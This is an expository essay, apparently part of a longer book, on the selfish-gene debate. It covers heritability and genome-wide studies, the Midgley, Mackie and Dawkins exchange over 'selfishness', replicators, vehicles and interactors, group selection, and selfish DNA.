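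The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance, in a particular population, that comes from genetic differences between the people in it. If V_G is the variance due to genetic differences and V_E the variance due to differences in environment, then in the simplest case

H² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

Both terms can change while everyone's genes stay the same. Phenylketonuria is the standard example. Children with this condition inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins in food. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain, usually causing severe intellectual disability. Hospitals now test newborns for the condition, and affected babies who start a diet very low in phenylalanine early and keep to it mostly grow up with intelligence in the normal range.

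The formula can be illustrated with invented numbers for a group of children, half of whom have phenylketonuria. When all of them eat ordinary food, the affected children score an average of 50 points lower on an intelligence test. Each half of the group is then 25 points from the overall mean, so V_G is 25², or 625. If differences in upbringing add a variance of 100, heritability is 625/725, or 86 per cent. If every affected child had instead been on the diet from birth, and the gap were only 4 points, V_G would be 2², or 4, and heritability would be 4/104, or about 4 per cent. Changing only the affected children's diet would make a trait that looked overwhelmingly genetic almost entirely environmental.

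A low heritability can mislead too. Human beings have two legs because of their genes, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents and surgery, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero.

None of this shows that highly heritable traits are easy to change. Doctors can treat phenylketonuria with a diet because biochemists found out what goes wrong. For most behavioural traits, nobody knows of a comparable treatment. There may be none, and we can't work out from a trait's heritability whether one exists.

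### What genome-wide studies have found

In 1975 the signers wrote that Wilson relied on "the unproven assumption that genes for behavior exist". Geneticists have since found thousands of such genes, in Dawkins's sense of "gene for", using genome-wide association studies. These studies test many places in the genome, one at a time, to see whether people with one version of the DNA differ on average from people with another.

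In 2022, Okbay, Wu and colleagues, in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, combined data on 3,037,499 people and found 3,952 variants associated with how long people stay in education, compared with 1,271 in an earlier study of about 1.1 million people. For personality, Dolan (2026), in *A genome-wide analysis of up to 1.14 million people identified 1,260 loci*, reports associations with the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. Pedro (2026), in *Genes matter for personality, but they don’t determine it*, adds that 824 of these loci were new and that each has a tiny effect.

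Okbay and colleagues combined the variants' tiny effects into a single score for each person, called a polygenic index, which accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variance in education. But an allele can correlate with education without affecting the child who carries it. It may be more common in a region that happens to have better schools, or it may influence how parents who carry it bring up their children.

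Researchers can avoid this problem by studying families. Chance decides which of a parent's two alleles a child gets, so accounting for both parents' DNA lets researchers isolate the effect of this chance inheritance. Okbay and colleagues found that these direct effects made up only about half of the association between the index and education. Variance explained depends on the square of an association, so direct effects account for about a quarter of the variance the index explains, or 3 to 4 per cent of the total variance in education.

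In the newest large study of this kind, *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) used DNA from up to 41,761 Norwegian mother-father-child trios per trait. They estimated how much of the variance in four childhood traits common genetic variants account for, first in the ordinary way and then accounting for the parents' DNA. Standard errors are in brackets.

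| Trait | Ordinary estimate | Within families |
|---|---|---|
| Height at 7 | 35% (3) | 22% (5) |
| School test scores at 10 | 31% (2) | 22% (3) |
| Hours of sleep at 7 | 5% (2) | 1% (4) |
| Depressive symptoms at 8 | 6% (3) | 11% (5) |

For school achievement, a bit under a third of the apparent genetic influence disappeared. The figure for depressive symptoms rose, but the errors are so large that the rise may well be noise. The number of individual variants linked to school achievement fell from 26 to 1, partly because the within-family estimates are less precise, so fewer variants would have passed the test anyway. There is also good evidence that some of the influence is real. Children in the top tenth on the school tests had, on average, inherited more of the education-linked alleles than expected from their parents' average.

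How much estimates shrink varies widely. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) puts the environmental part of polygenic prediction at 10 to 65 per cent. *Genetic associations with educational fields* found no significant shrinkage, although its strongest index explained only about half a per cent of the variation. According to Dolan, the associations with personality also persisted within families.

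The evidence counts against genetic determinism, but also against the view that behaviour has nothing to do with genetic differences. Geneticists themselves warn against using DNA to predict how a person's life will go. In November 2026 a team led by Jian Yang at Westlake University reported 33 genetic signals associated with education in 448,558 East Asians. Liu (2026) writes in *西湖大学最新研究发现：“读书天赋”与33个遗传变异位点相关* that the team insisted nobody should use the results to predict how a child will do at school.

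Kitcher's version of the charge that sociobiology rests on weak evidence still holds. Genome-wide studies compare people who differ now, so they provide little evidence about traits that everyone shares, which were Wilson's main subject. They also don't show what selection favoured. Thousands of variants are associated with years of schooling, but schools didn't exist for nearly all of human history, so any effect those variants had on our ancestors must have been on something else.

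Wilson's guess about men and women is also still a guess, and the method that works for other genes can't easily test it. Chance determines a child's sex, as it does the rest of the DNA the child inherits. But parents, teachers and employers can nearly always see a child's sex and treat the child accordingly, whereas they can't see which obscure genetic variants the child has. So a difference between brothers and sisters could come from their genes, from how people treat them, or from both. The political objection to presenting Wilson's guess as a limit on reform therefore still stands.

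## Midgley, Mackie and Dawkins on selfishness, 1978–1983

While Wilson's critics asked for evidence that genes shape human society, Dawkins and two philosophers argued in the journal *Philosophy* about what "selfish" means and whether selfish genes make selfish people. The argument began when Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, explained *The Selfish Gene* to moral philosophers and suggested what they might learn from it. This annoyed Mary Midgley, who taught philosophy at Newcastle. Her *Gene-juggling* (1979) attacked both men, and Dawkins so fiercely that he wrote of her "transparent spite". Both replied in October 1981, Dawkins in the article that explained what a "gene for" something is, and Mackie in *Genes and Egoism* (1981). Mackie died that December. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for losing her temper but kept her main objections.

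Mackie had been clear that the biological dispute wasn't about conscious motives. Wolves do things that help the pack, and he set aside whether they mean to. He asked whether wolves could have evolved this behavior because it helped packs, and he accepted Dawkins's answer that in general they could not.

### Cheats, suckers and grudgers

Mackie took his main example from Dawkins. In it, dangerous ticks infest a species of bird. A bird can pick ticks off most of its body but can't reach the top of its head, so it needs another bird to groom it there. Dawkins imagined three inherited "strategies", none of which requires a bird to plan anything. A sucker grooms any bird that needs it. A cheat accepts grooming and never returns it. A grudger grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it before, but won't groom a bird that has cheated it.

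If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats do better, because they get groomed without spending time grooming others. They take over, even if the ticks then kill them all. Cheating is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once nearly all the birds do it, the alternatives can't spread.

Grudgers make a second stable outcome possible, as a simplified version of the model shows. Suppose that any two birds meet n times, and that each can groom the other at every meeting. A bird gains b when another grooms it and loses c when it does the grooming. Two grudgers groom each other every time, so each gains n(b − c). A grudger that meets a cheat grooms it once, loses c, and then stops, while the cheat gains b. Two cheats gain nothing from each other. If g is the share of grudgers and all the other birds are cheats, grudgers do better than cheats when

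gn(b − c) − (1 − g)c > gb

which simplifies to

g > c / ((n − 1)(b − c))

When b is 3, c is 1 and birds meet six times, grudgers win if they make up more than a tenth of the population and die out if they make up less. If birds meet 21 times, the threshold falls to one in forty.

Suckers can allow cheats to outscore grudgers. Again with six meetings and the same values of b and c, if 20 per cent of the birds are cheats and the rest are grudgers, a grudger scores 9.4 on average and a cheat 2.4. If 20 per cent are still cheats but 50 per cent are suckers and 30 per cent are grudgers, a grudger still scores 9.4, but a cheat scores 9.9 because it can exploit the same sucker six times.

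Mackie saw that a model with two stable outcomes allows some group selection. Suppose the birds live in several isolated regions, and by chance some regions start with enough grudgers and others with too few. The first become all grudgers and the others all cheats. The ticks then wipe out the cheats, and grudgers recolonise the empty regions. Every surviving bird is now a grudger, partly because whole populations of cheats went extinct. Mackie called this "a bit of group selection after all", though he admitted that it needs special conditions.

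Dawkins took Mackie's suggestion seriously. Group selection needs the differences between groups to be large compared with the differences among members of each group. In Mackie's case, selection within each group pushes the group to one extreme or the other, which keeps the groups different. Dawkins wrote that if mathematical models supported the idea, Mackie's article would be a useful contribution to biology.

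Mackie's moral lesson was more doubtful. He compared grudgers to ordinary people, who repay good with good and evil with evil, and suckers to saints. Socrates and Jesus had told people to return good for evil, which in the model would let cheats flourish and could drive everyone extinct. Mackie thought this gave "fresh support" to Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. He then withdrew most of this claim, noting that saints were still rare after two thousand years of such preaching, and that nobody can infer what people ought to do directly from what happens among animals.

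### What the model leaves out

Midgley thought the model was useless for understanding either animals or saints. Birds and mammals groom their relatives and companions, not all comers. Socrates and Christ were talking about enemies, a small class of people who present a real problem, and neither told people to be equally helpful to everybody. If people treated everyone who returned their help as a friend and everyone who didn't as an enemy, she argued, a man would usually have his employer as his best friend and always have his children as enemies.

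She also doubted that animals bear grudges much. Jane Goodall had watched a male chimpanzee, Mike, viciously attack a female called Flo. Flo hurried after him, screaming, her hand still bleeding, and crouched. Mike patted her head until she was quiet and then pressed his lips to her brow. Goodall's chimpanzees seemed to want to repair the relationship more than to punish anyone. Midgley pointed out that a community of grudgers would be very insecure, since its members could never forgive a lapse.

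Dawkins answered that models are supposed to be simplified. Physicists imagine trains that travel at nearly the speed of light, he said, and only a pedant would object that no train can go so fast. This is a good defence of his own use of the model, to show that helping could evolve through reciprocity, but a worse defence of Mackie's remark about Nietzsche. Someone who forgives an enemy knows who the enemy is, whereas a sucker in the model treats all birds alike. Midgley was therefore right that we can't learn anything from the model about what forgiveness does. She wrote in her 1983 reply that gaps that don't matter in a theoretical discussion matter much more when the claims are larger.

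She was wrong, though, to think that reciprocity requires calculation. Dawkins described the small cleaner fish that pick parasites off larger fish, sometimes swimming inside their mouths. A large fish could eat the cleaner once it had finished, but it usually doesn't. The cleaner stays in one place and the large fish keeps coming back there, so large fish that spare their cleaners get cleaned again. Neither fish needs to work out the benefits, and because they meet at the same place each time, neither needs to remember past favours.

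Midgley's own explanation of why social animals help their friends was "liking and affection". That may well be true, and it's compatible with the theory. Affection could be the proximate mechanism, in Mayr's sense, and the benefits of having helpful friends could be part of the ultimate explanation of why animals feel it.

*The Selfish Gene debate* (2022), a set of draft notes on the exchange, describes Midgley's 1979 article as mainly an attack based on evidence from animal behaviour that Dawkins had missed. But Dawkins hadn't missed her chief example, that parents look after young who will never repay them. He asked who was supposed to be surprised by it, and he had already written far more about parental care than about reciprocity.

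### Effects and motives

Midgley opened her article by saying that genes can't be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". She took Dawkins's central claim to be that human emotions are entirely self-interested, and believed he had tried to prove it by speculating about the emotions of genes.

This was a serious misreading. Dawkins pointed out that his book defined acts as selfish or altruistic by their effects on survival. Even an oak tree, without any feelings, could be altruistic in this sense if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so let more light through to nearby saplings. Selection might favour this if the saplings were its close relatives. Biologists generally used the words this way, much as physicists said that certain particles have "charm". Dawkins added that he disapproved of egoism and doubted whether human emotions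 were fundamentally selfish.

Later writers have mostly sided with Dawkins on this point. Butterflies and Wheels' *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* quotes Midgley's summary of his central claim and reports that even Andrew Brown, who usually sympathised with her, thought her account of the theory was about as wrong as it could be.

In 1983 Midgley shifted to a better argument. She accepted that biologists used "selfish" in a technical sense and asked why anyone would choose that word when "self-preserving", "self-replicating" and "competitive" were available. The comparison with physics supports her case. The two meanings of "charm" are too far apart for anyone to mistake a sentence about a charmed particle for one about a charming person, but many of Dawkins's sentences about selfishness make sense, and sound rather exciting, in the everyday meaning. He also wrote of "ruthless selfishness"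 on the second page of his book but didn't define selfishness until the fourth. Midgley thought a careful writer would have avoided such phrases and, above all, kept the word out of the title.

Dawkins's poor choice of the word "selfish" would matter less if he had always stuck to his definition of it. In his first chapter he wrote, "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." By his definition, whether a baby is selfish depends on how its behaviour affects other people's chances of survival, and nothing he had said about genes showed that people are selfish in that way. Much of the book explains how selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. The claim that we are born selfish follows much more easily if "selfish" describes a motive that genes have and pass on to us, which is the view he said he didn't hold.

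Midgley found another example at the end of the book, where Dawkins suggests that people might cultivate "pure, disinterested altruism", which he says "has no place in nature". Altruism in the technical sense is common in nature, as when a bee stings a honey thief, so it looks as if he was now talking about motives and treating this sort of altruism as a sham. The sentence would still be false if "disinterested" altruism meant help that does the helper's genes no good, because a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo gives that kind of help.

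Midgley had written in 1979 that Dawkins could get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish" only by attributing motives. She was right about these two passages but wrong to think that the rest of the book depended on them, because its account of how alleles spread works just as well without them.

In his introduction to the 2006 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete "that rogue sentence" and others like it. He explained that he had only begun to think clearly about the difference between genes and the organisms that carry them in 1978. He did not withdraw, and did not need to withdraw, the claim that genes are selfish in the technical sense. The 2026 anniversary edition reprints that introduction.

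The quarrel continued after the correction. RE:ONLINE's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins* lists a 2009 Guardian article by Midgley whose subtitle says that Dawkins went further than Hobbes and "ended up ludicrously wrong". When her book *The Solitary Self: Darwin and the Selfish Gene* appeared as the first in a series about heretics, a 2011 post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True mocked it as more of the same.

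### Whether genes compete alone

Midgley had an objection to the genetics that did not depend on the word "selfish". She argued that if selection worked by competition between single genes, all behaviour would have to come in separate pieces, each controlled by one gene. But genes depend on one another, and most affect many traits. She said the bees that clean out diseased grubs were an isolated and unproven example of behaviour controlled in this way.

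Midgley's conclusion doesn't follow, because a gene can make a difference to a trait without determining it alone, as Dawkins's recipe comparison shows. She also considered the correct reading, that each gene competes only with its own alleles, but decided that Dawkins "cannot really mean" this because she thought it would allow genes to co-operate everywhere else and so destroy his case. Dawkins did mean this, as his rowing analogy shows. Oarsmen compete for the same seat in the boat, and do better by rowing well with the occupants of the other seats.

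Some of Dawkins's phrases made the mistake easier. He wrote that a gene for sexual reproduction "manipulates all the other genes for its own selfish ends". Midgley said that in a student's essay this would simply be a bad mistake. Only a reader who already knew the theory could translate it into the sensible claim that an allele which causes sexual reproduction might spread even if other genes in the same body lose by it.

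Midgley also thought that Dawkins had made his thesis empty. He had defined a gene as a piece of chromosome that lasts long enough for selection to act on it, and remarked that this definition meant he couldn't help being right. Mackie had answered this objection the year before. He agreed that it's nearly a tautology that selection acts on whatever lasts long enough, but argued that it's a fact about the world that only small pieces of chromosomes last, because chromosomes swap segments. Dawkins added that he wasn't looking for an indivisible unit, and that a run of neighbouring genes can count as one gene if selection would remove it sooner than recombination would break it up.

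Midgley's more lasting point was to question why anyone would want a single fundamental unit. She asked what the fundamental unit of economics is. An economist might choose a coin, a worker, a factory or a market exchange, depending on the problem, without expecting to reduce the others to it. Dawkins agreed that bodies come between genes and the environment, and mentioned that the philosopher David Hull, whose word for such bodies is "interactors", was working on the difficulties. Dawkins's argument from permanence was enough to show that genes are a useful unit, but not that they are the single fundamental one.

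### Gangsters and desert travellers

Dawkins had compared our genes to a man who has prospered among Chicago gangsters and is therefore probably tough. Midgley compared them instead to several travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert alone, and who may often have unknowingly used up resources that would have saved other people's lives. We can be sure that the travellers were strong, but we can't conclude that they were callous, because they didn't know what they were doing, and genes don't either.

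The travellers were selfish in Dawkins's technical sense, because they survived at others' expense, so the comparison doesn't count against what he said about genes. It does show that we can't infer a motive from survival, even when it harmed other people. The gangster comparison makes this easy to miss, because we already know a good deal about the motives of men who succeed in organised crime.

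Dawkins protested that Midgley had accused him of telling people that they were gangsters, when he had been talking about genes. He said he could just as well have used a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England, since his point was that the world in which someone has prospered tells you something about him. That is fair, and the bishop is a better example than the gangster. A bishop may have risen through devotion, ambition or skill on committees, so his success plainly leaves his motives unclear.

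Midgley added that strength depends on the strains of the time. People's genes have equipped them for the challenges they have met so far. Pugnacity was part of that equipment, but she said it had since become one of the main dangers. So even if we correctly infer a present trait from past survival, that doesn't tell us whether the trait will keep helping anyone survive.

### "The literal truth"

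Midgley had expected Dawkins to say that "survival machines" was a metaphor, but he refused. He wrote that the sentence calling us "robot vehicles blindly programmed" to preserve our genes was "the literal truth", provided that one defined certain key words as biologists do.

Midgley replied that Dawkins had discussed only the definitions of "gene" and "selfish", when the words that needed attention were "machine", "vehicle" and "blindly programmed". She argued that literal programming requires a conscious programmer. She also argued that a vehicle is separate from its user, as a car is from its driver, whereas genes are parts of the body that supposedly carries them.

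This is slightly unfair about "machine". Dawkins had written in 1981 that bodies tend to have what it takes to propagate genes, and that we may *therefore* regard them as survival machines. That works as a definition and makes the claim true, but much weaker than the original sentence. It now means only that bodies have features that spread genes, and implies nothing about what the owner of the body is trying to do. For "programmed", Dawkins had used the comparison with a chess program, which explains the idea well but doesn't make it literal.

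Midgley feared that readers of the more dramatic version would believe they were robots and give up trying to improve things. She illustrated this with a story about Edward Youmans, who popularised Herbert Spencer's social philosophy in America. Youmans once denounced the corruption of New York to the reformer Henry George. When George asked what he was going to do about it, Youmans said "Nothing", because it was all a matter of evolution, and things might improve in four or five thousand years. Midgley acknowledged that Dawkins had by then written an "admirable" chapter separating determinism from fatalism, but she complained that the famous sentence still came without any such warning.

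### Who rebels

Dawkins advised us to rebel against our genes and memes, but if they have made us what we are, it is unclear who is left to rebel. Midgley objected that he "does not explain who the 'we' are" that have escaped. In 1983 she wrote that if we are nothing but gene machines, his advice is as futile as asking a chess machine to play leap-frog.

Dawkins didn't take up the question in 1981. In his notes to the 1989 edition, he answered briefly that our brains "are separate and independent enough from our genes to rebel against them". This meets Midgley's objection as she first put it. For us to rebel, it's enough that genes built a brain with aims of its own and that some of those aims lead to actions that don't spread genes. No part of a person has to have escaped the influence of genes. The psychologist Keith Stanovich later worked out an answer of this kind in detail.

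But rebellion also requires a motive. Midgley asked how people could even form the idea of a generous society if their emotional make-up included no kindly feelings. Appealing to culture only moves the problem from genes to memes, since, as Mackie had noted, we can turn against some memes only with the help of others. He also doubted whether "we" could act together at all, because humanity has no single mind with which to plan, and even a small group of rational people may be unable to agree on a consistent set of preferences.

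Midgley's argument about kindly feelings seems right, and Dawkins had accepted most of its premises. He had warned readers who hoped for an unselfish society to "expect little help from biological nature". Yet he agreed that selection has made parents care for their young, and he doubted that our emotions are basically selfish. If so, the wish to be generous can come from the biological nature he told us not to count on.

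### What a theory of selection can settle

By 1983 Midgley thought the dispute about genes, individuals and groups had little to do with what animals are like. Wolves hunt together whichever side is right. She wrote that how far their sociable behaviour extends beyond their relatives is an empirical question that "cannot be settled in advance by any theory of selection processes".

This goes a little too far if it means that we learn nothing from the theory. Hamilton's rule gives us good reason not to expect an inherited habit of helping random strangers at great loss to oneself, unless something else makes up for the loss. The cleaner fish are a typical example of how such theories work. According to the theory of reciprocity, large fish may spare their cleaners if both keep returning to the same place, but biologists still have to find out whether they do.

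Midgley herself drew a conclusion about motives from a theory of selection when she argued that kin selection refutes psychological egoism, the view that everyone ultimately acts for their own benefit. She reasoned that creatures that each cared only about their own safety would have died out once their young came to need long and demanding care. But this shows only that parents must have *acted* for their young. A bird that fed its chicks because it couldn't bear their noise would raise them just as well as a bird that was fond of them, as long as feeding was the only way to stop the noise. To tell the two birds apart, one would have to see what each did when it could escape the noise by flying away.

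## Replicators, vehicles and interactors, from 1978

*The Selfish Gene* had already distinguished genes, which get copied, from the bodies that carry them. From 1978 Dawkins used more general terms for the two roles, "replicator" and "vehicle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes the definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". "Gene" was too narrow because selection might also work on things other than DNA, such as the memes he had proposed for culture. "Replicator" also left the size of the unit open. Dawkins wrote that if animals reproduced sexually but their chromosomes never swapped segments, each whole chromosome would be a replicator, and that in an asexual species the entire genome is one.

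A vehicle is a fairly distinct thing, usually a body, that houses replicators and that we can regard as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". Dawkins denied that a body is ever a replicator, even in species that reproduce asexually. If an asexual female stick insect loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six legs, but they can inherit a change to a gene in her eggs.

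Dawkins divided replicators in two ways. An active replicator affects its own chances of getting copied, as an allele for speed does in a deer. A passive replicator, such as a stretch of DNA that cells never transcribe and has no effect on the body, doesn't. A germ-line replicator, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, can be the ancestor of an endless line of copies. The DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead-end replicator. Cells copy it while the wing grows, but every copy dies with the chicken.

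Dawkins expected the living world to be full of adaptations for preserving active germ-line replicators. But dead-end replicators can also undergo selection. In B-cells, a kind of immune cell, the genes for antibodies mutate very often, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply. An animal's antibodies therefore improve during an infection, through selection among replicators that will die with the animal.

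### What selection can see

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had signed the letter against Wilson, objected in 1977 that natural selection can't "see" genes. A wolf catches or misses a whole deer and can't pick out an allele. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) explains Gould's argument that selection could act on single genes only if each gene produced its own piece of the body, which isn't how development works.

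Dawkins agreed that genes don't "literally face the cutting edge of natural selection". But he thought objections like Gould's confused replicators with vehicles. Bodies live or die, and copies of genes become more or less common as a result, so "replicator survival and vehicle selection are two aspects of the same process". Gould's point would refute the claim that genes are vehicles, but Dawkins had claimed only that they are replicators. Selection among genes also doesn't require a body to be a patchwork, since the coach in Dawkins's rowing analogy finds the better rowers by racing only whole crews.

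Godfrey-Smith thinks that the two sides agreed about what selection requires, but that Dawkins stressed the passing on of structure while Gould stressed differences in survival. That seems right, though it leaves open whether describing evolution in terms of genes also identifies its causes, which became a separate dispute in the 1980s.

### Hull's interactors

The philosopher David Hull redrew the distinction in 1980 so that the two roles had equal importance. He defined a replicator as an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication. An interactor is an entity that interacts directly with its environment, as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. As a result, lineages evolve rather than individual organisms. A species of deer, for example, may get faster over the generations.

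Hull preferred "interactor" because "vehicle" suggests something passive that its genes steer, whereas an organism acts for itself. Sterelny points out in *Return of the group* that "interactor" also names a general role in selection, while "vehicle" describes the special role of organisms. A piece of DNA that spreads by getting extra copies of itself made within a cell can be an interactor but not a vehicle, because it can't contain itself. A bacterium can be an interactor and, by Hull's definition, also a replicator, since it passes on its structure when it divides. Dawkins would have counted only its genome as a replicator.

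In Hull's terms, "organisms are vehicles for their genes" means that organisms interact with their surroundings as wholes, and that how well they do so causes some genes to spread more than others. This version of the claim does not imply that genes are passengers or that organisms work on their behalf.

### Four questions about a deer

Even after Hull introduced his terms, people who asked "what is the unit of selection?" often meant different things. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, divides the question into four. All four can be asked about a herd in which the faster deer escape wolves more often.

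| Role | Question | Answer for the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactor | What meets the environment as a whole, so that replicators spread unequally? | The individual deer, which a wolf catches or misses |
| Replicator | What passes on its structure in copies? | The alleles that make some deer faster |
| Beneficiary | What gains from the process in the long run? | The surviving alleles, according to Dawkins; one could also say the lineage of deer |
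| Manifestor of adaptation | What has the adaptation? | The individual deer, which has the fast legs |

The last answer depends on what "adaptation" means. In a weak sense, an adaptation is any trait that selection has made common. Dark peppered moths, for example, already existed before selection made them common in industrial areas. In a stronger sense, selection must have built something new that suits its owner's way of life. The beaks of Darwin's finches, for example, changed to fit particular foods and took shapes outside their ancestors' range. If selection only makes the fastest of today's deer more common, their speed is an adaptation in the weak sense, but if it eventually gives them longer legs than any deer in the original herd had, the legs are an adaptation in both senses.

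Dawkins let his answer to the beneficiary question decide the others. On Lloyd's reading, he argued that replicators are the beneficiaries of selection because they last, and then counted adaptations as theirs too. In *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) he was willing to say that wings are for flying and webs for catching insects, but he called it a "forbidden question" to ask what DNA is for, because "DNA itself just is". This doesn't quite fit the fact that DNA's structure is well adapted to copying.

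Selection favoured eyes because they helped animals to see. Godfrey-Smith argues that once we know which animals and which alleles did better because of eyes, there is no further fact about who "ultimately" benefited. If he is right, no observation could settle the argument, which is a good explanation of why it has been so hard to finish.

We can't learn what a deer wants from any of the four answers. The beneficiary question is the easiest to mistake for a question about wants, but gamblers don't play for the sake of the casino, even though it is the long-run beneficiary of gambling. The question about adaptations comes closest, because a want can be an adaptation. If fear of wolves became common because it helped deer escape, then it is an adaptation of the deer, just as their legs are. But sharp hearing would have the same entry in the table, so a biologist has to study deer to find out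 whether they are afraid, and of what.

### Whether a group can be a vehicle

In *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* (1994), the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober used Dawkins's term to write that the fundamental question about groups was whether they could be "vehicles" of selection.

An invented example shows how a group could play this role. Two groups each contain 100 animals, some of which help everyone in their group. Each animal has ten offspring plus five times the fraction of helpers in its group, except that helpers have one fewer.

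| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per helper | 10 | 13 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 11 | 14 | 11.6 |
| Helpers among the offspring | 18.5% | 78.8% | 51.7% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because groups with more helpers produce more offspring. The gain won't last unless the offspring form new groups that again differ in their share of helpers. Relatives staying together is an obvious way to produce such groups, and Wilson and Sober treated kin selection as a special case of group selection.

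Wilson accepts that the allele for helping still counts as a selfish gene here. In a post for ProSocial World (2022), he imagined Dawkins conceding that altruism can evolve by selection between groups while still calling the result gene selfishness. Dawkins had not made that concession, and Wilson listed the vehicle argument among the "guns" that Dawkins kept firing after they had run out of ammunition.

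Dawkins had answered in *Burying the vehicle* (1994) that he "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". By then he held that selection depends on the effects replicators have on the world, whether or not those effects are grouped in bodies, so a spider's web matters in the same way as its legs. In *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, he still calls the organism "a deeply salient unit" because its genes normally share a single route into future generations, so what helps one gene get there tends to help the rest. By this standard, a honeybee colony, which reproduces mostly through its queen, is a much better vehicle than a herd of deer, in which each animal breeds for itself.

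This reply weakens the slogan that organisms are vehicles, because the theory no longer needs the concept. It also gives no reason to think that selection between groups is weak, since if vehicles don't matter, it doesn't matter that groups make poor ones. In laboratory experiments, populations have responded quickly when researchers selected among whole groups, so groups can at least be interactors under some conditions.

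Wilson and Sober used "vehicle" loosely, which made their case harder to assess. Alroy and Levine (1994), in *Driving both ways*, found two criteria in Wilson and Sober's article, that groups differ in fitness and that the members of a group share a fate, and argued that the two can't be applied together consistently. The groups in the example above differ in fitness, but their members don't share a fate, since non-helpers do better than helpers in both groups.

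Wilson and Sober also wrote that groups can be organisms "to the extent that they are vehicles of selection". Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, objected that this confuses a process with one of its possible products. Selection between groups need not produce groups whose parts work together like the organs of a body. In Lloyd's terms, a group can be an interactor without having any adaptation of its own. John Maynard Smith, a longtime critic of group selection, had admitted in 1987 that he might be partly to blame for this sort of confusion. He had argued against adaptations for the good of the group and had taken "group selection" to imply them.

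Godfrey-Smith later added the requirement that a unit of selection must also reproduce. Groups that merely break up and re-form hardly reproduce, so he would describe most cases like the example as selection among individuals whose success depends on their neighbours.

### Selection without replicators

The same emphasis on reproduction led Godfrey-Smith to question whether selection needs replicators. He keeps the concept but defines it more modestly. One thing is a copy of another if the two are similar and the earlier one was involved in producing the later one in a way that explains the similarity. A photocopied page counts as a copy of the original, even though the machine does the copying. A child's thumb is not a copy of a parent's thumb, because the parent's thumb didn't give it its shape. The definition doesn't imply that a replicator programs or controls anything, and Godfrey-Smith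 suggests that "replicatee" would often be a better word.

He then argues that evolution by natural selection does not require replicators. He relies on the usual conditions for selection, as Lewontin set them out in 1970. One condition is that offspring tend to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. The resemblance need not be any closer than that, and any mechanism may produce it.

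The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two creatures that reproduce asexually. One has size 0.75 and three offspring, of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The other has size 1 and four offspring, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. None of the larger creature's offspring is the same size as its parent. But the average size of each creature's offspring equals the parent's size, and the larger creature has more offspring, so the mean size rises from 0.875 to 0.893 in one generation.

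Much weaker inheritance is enough. If the smaller creature's offspring averaged 0.85 and the larger one's 0.9, the parents' difference of 0.25 would shrink to 0.05 in their offspring, but the mean would still rise, to 0.879.

On Earth, genes usually explain why offspring resemble their parents, but Godfrey-Smith claims that this could have been otherwise. He imagines an organism that makes proteins from its DNA, destroys the DNA, and makes new DNA from the proteins at the end of its life. One could still say that the DNA sequence is copied indirectly. But if there were many more such changes of form, each affected by many other factors, nobody could pick out one thing responsible for the resemblance. Only the whole life cycle would transmit heritable differences. Some birdsong is a mild example of this, since a song passes from sound to a pattern in a young bird's brain and back to sound.

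*Replication without replicators* (Nanay 2009) defends a modified version of the older view, in which selection needs replication but what gets copied is a property rather than an entity. Another possible defence is that the replicator model describes what selection would do alone, and that when offspring differ from their parents, something like mutation is mixed in with selection. Either defence may save a useful model, but neither restores the lasting entity for whose benefit Dawkins thought adaptations exist.

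Animals in a population without replicators could still evolve hunger and a fear of predators, as long as hungry and fearful parents left more young and the young tended to resemble them. These animals would want food and safety much as other animals do, but they would not be vehicles, because they would have no replicators inside them.

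## Selfish genetic elements and the unity of the organism, from 1980

Dawkins argued for treating the organism as a unit because its genes share one route into the next generation, so what helps one tends to help the rest. In April 1980, *Nature* published two consecutive papers about DNA that can spread without helping the organism's other genes. Biologists now call a stretch of DNA a selfish genetic element if it raises its own transmission even at a cost to the organism carrying it. These elements are probably the best evidence for the gene's-eye view, because nobody can explain them by what is good for the organism. They also make it harder to understand why organisms look as if they have a single purpose.

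### Selfish DNA

The 1980 papers tried to explain why some organisms have so much DNA. Some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much as humans, and it is hard to believe that a salamander needs 20 times as many genes. Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, proposed that much of the extra DNA is there because it is good at getting copied within the genome. They defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself in the genome and makes no specific contribution to the phenotype. They credited Dawkins with a brief sketch of the idea in *The Selfish Gene*.

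Suppose an animal has one copy of such a sequence, on one chromosome of a pair. Half its offspring will inherit it. If the sequence is copied onto a chromosome of another pair before the animal reproduces, three-quarters will inherit at least one copy. The sequence can therefore spread through a population even though it doesn't benefit the animals.

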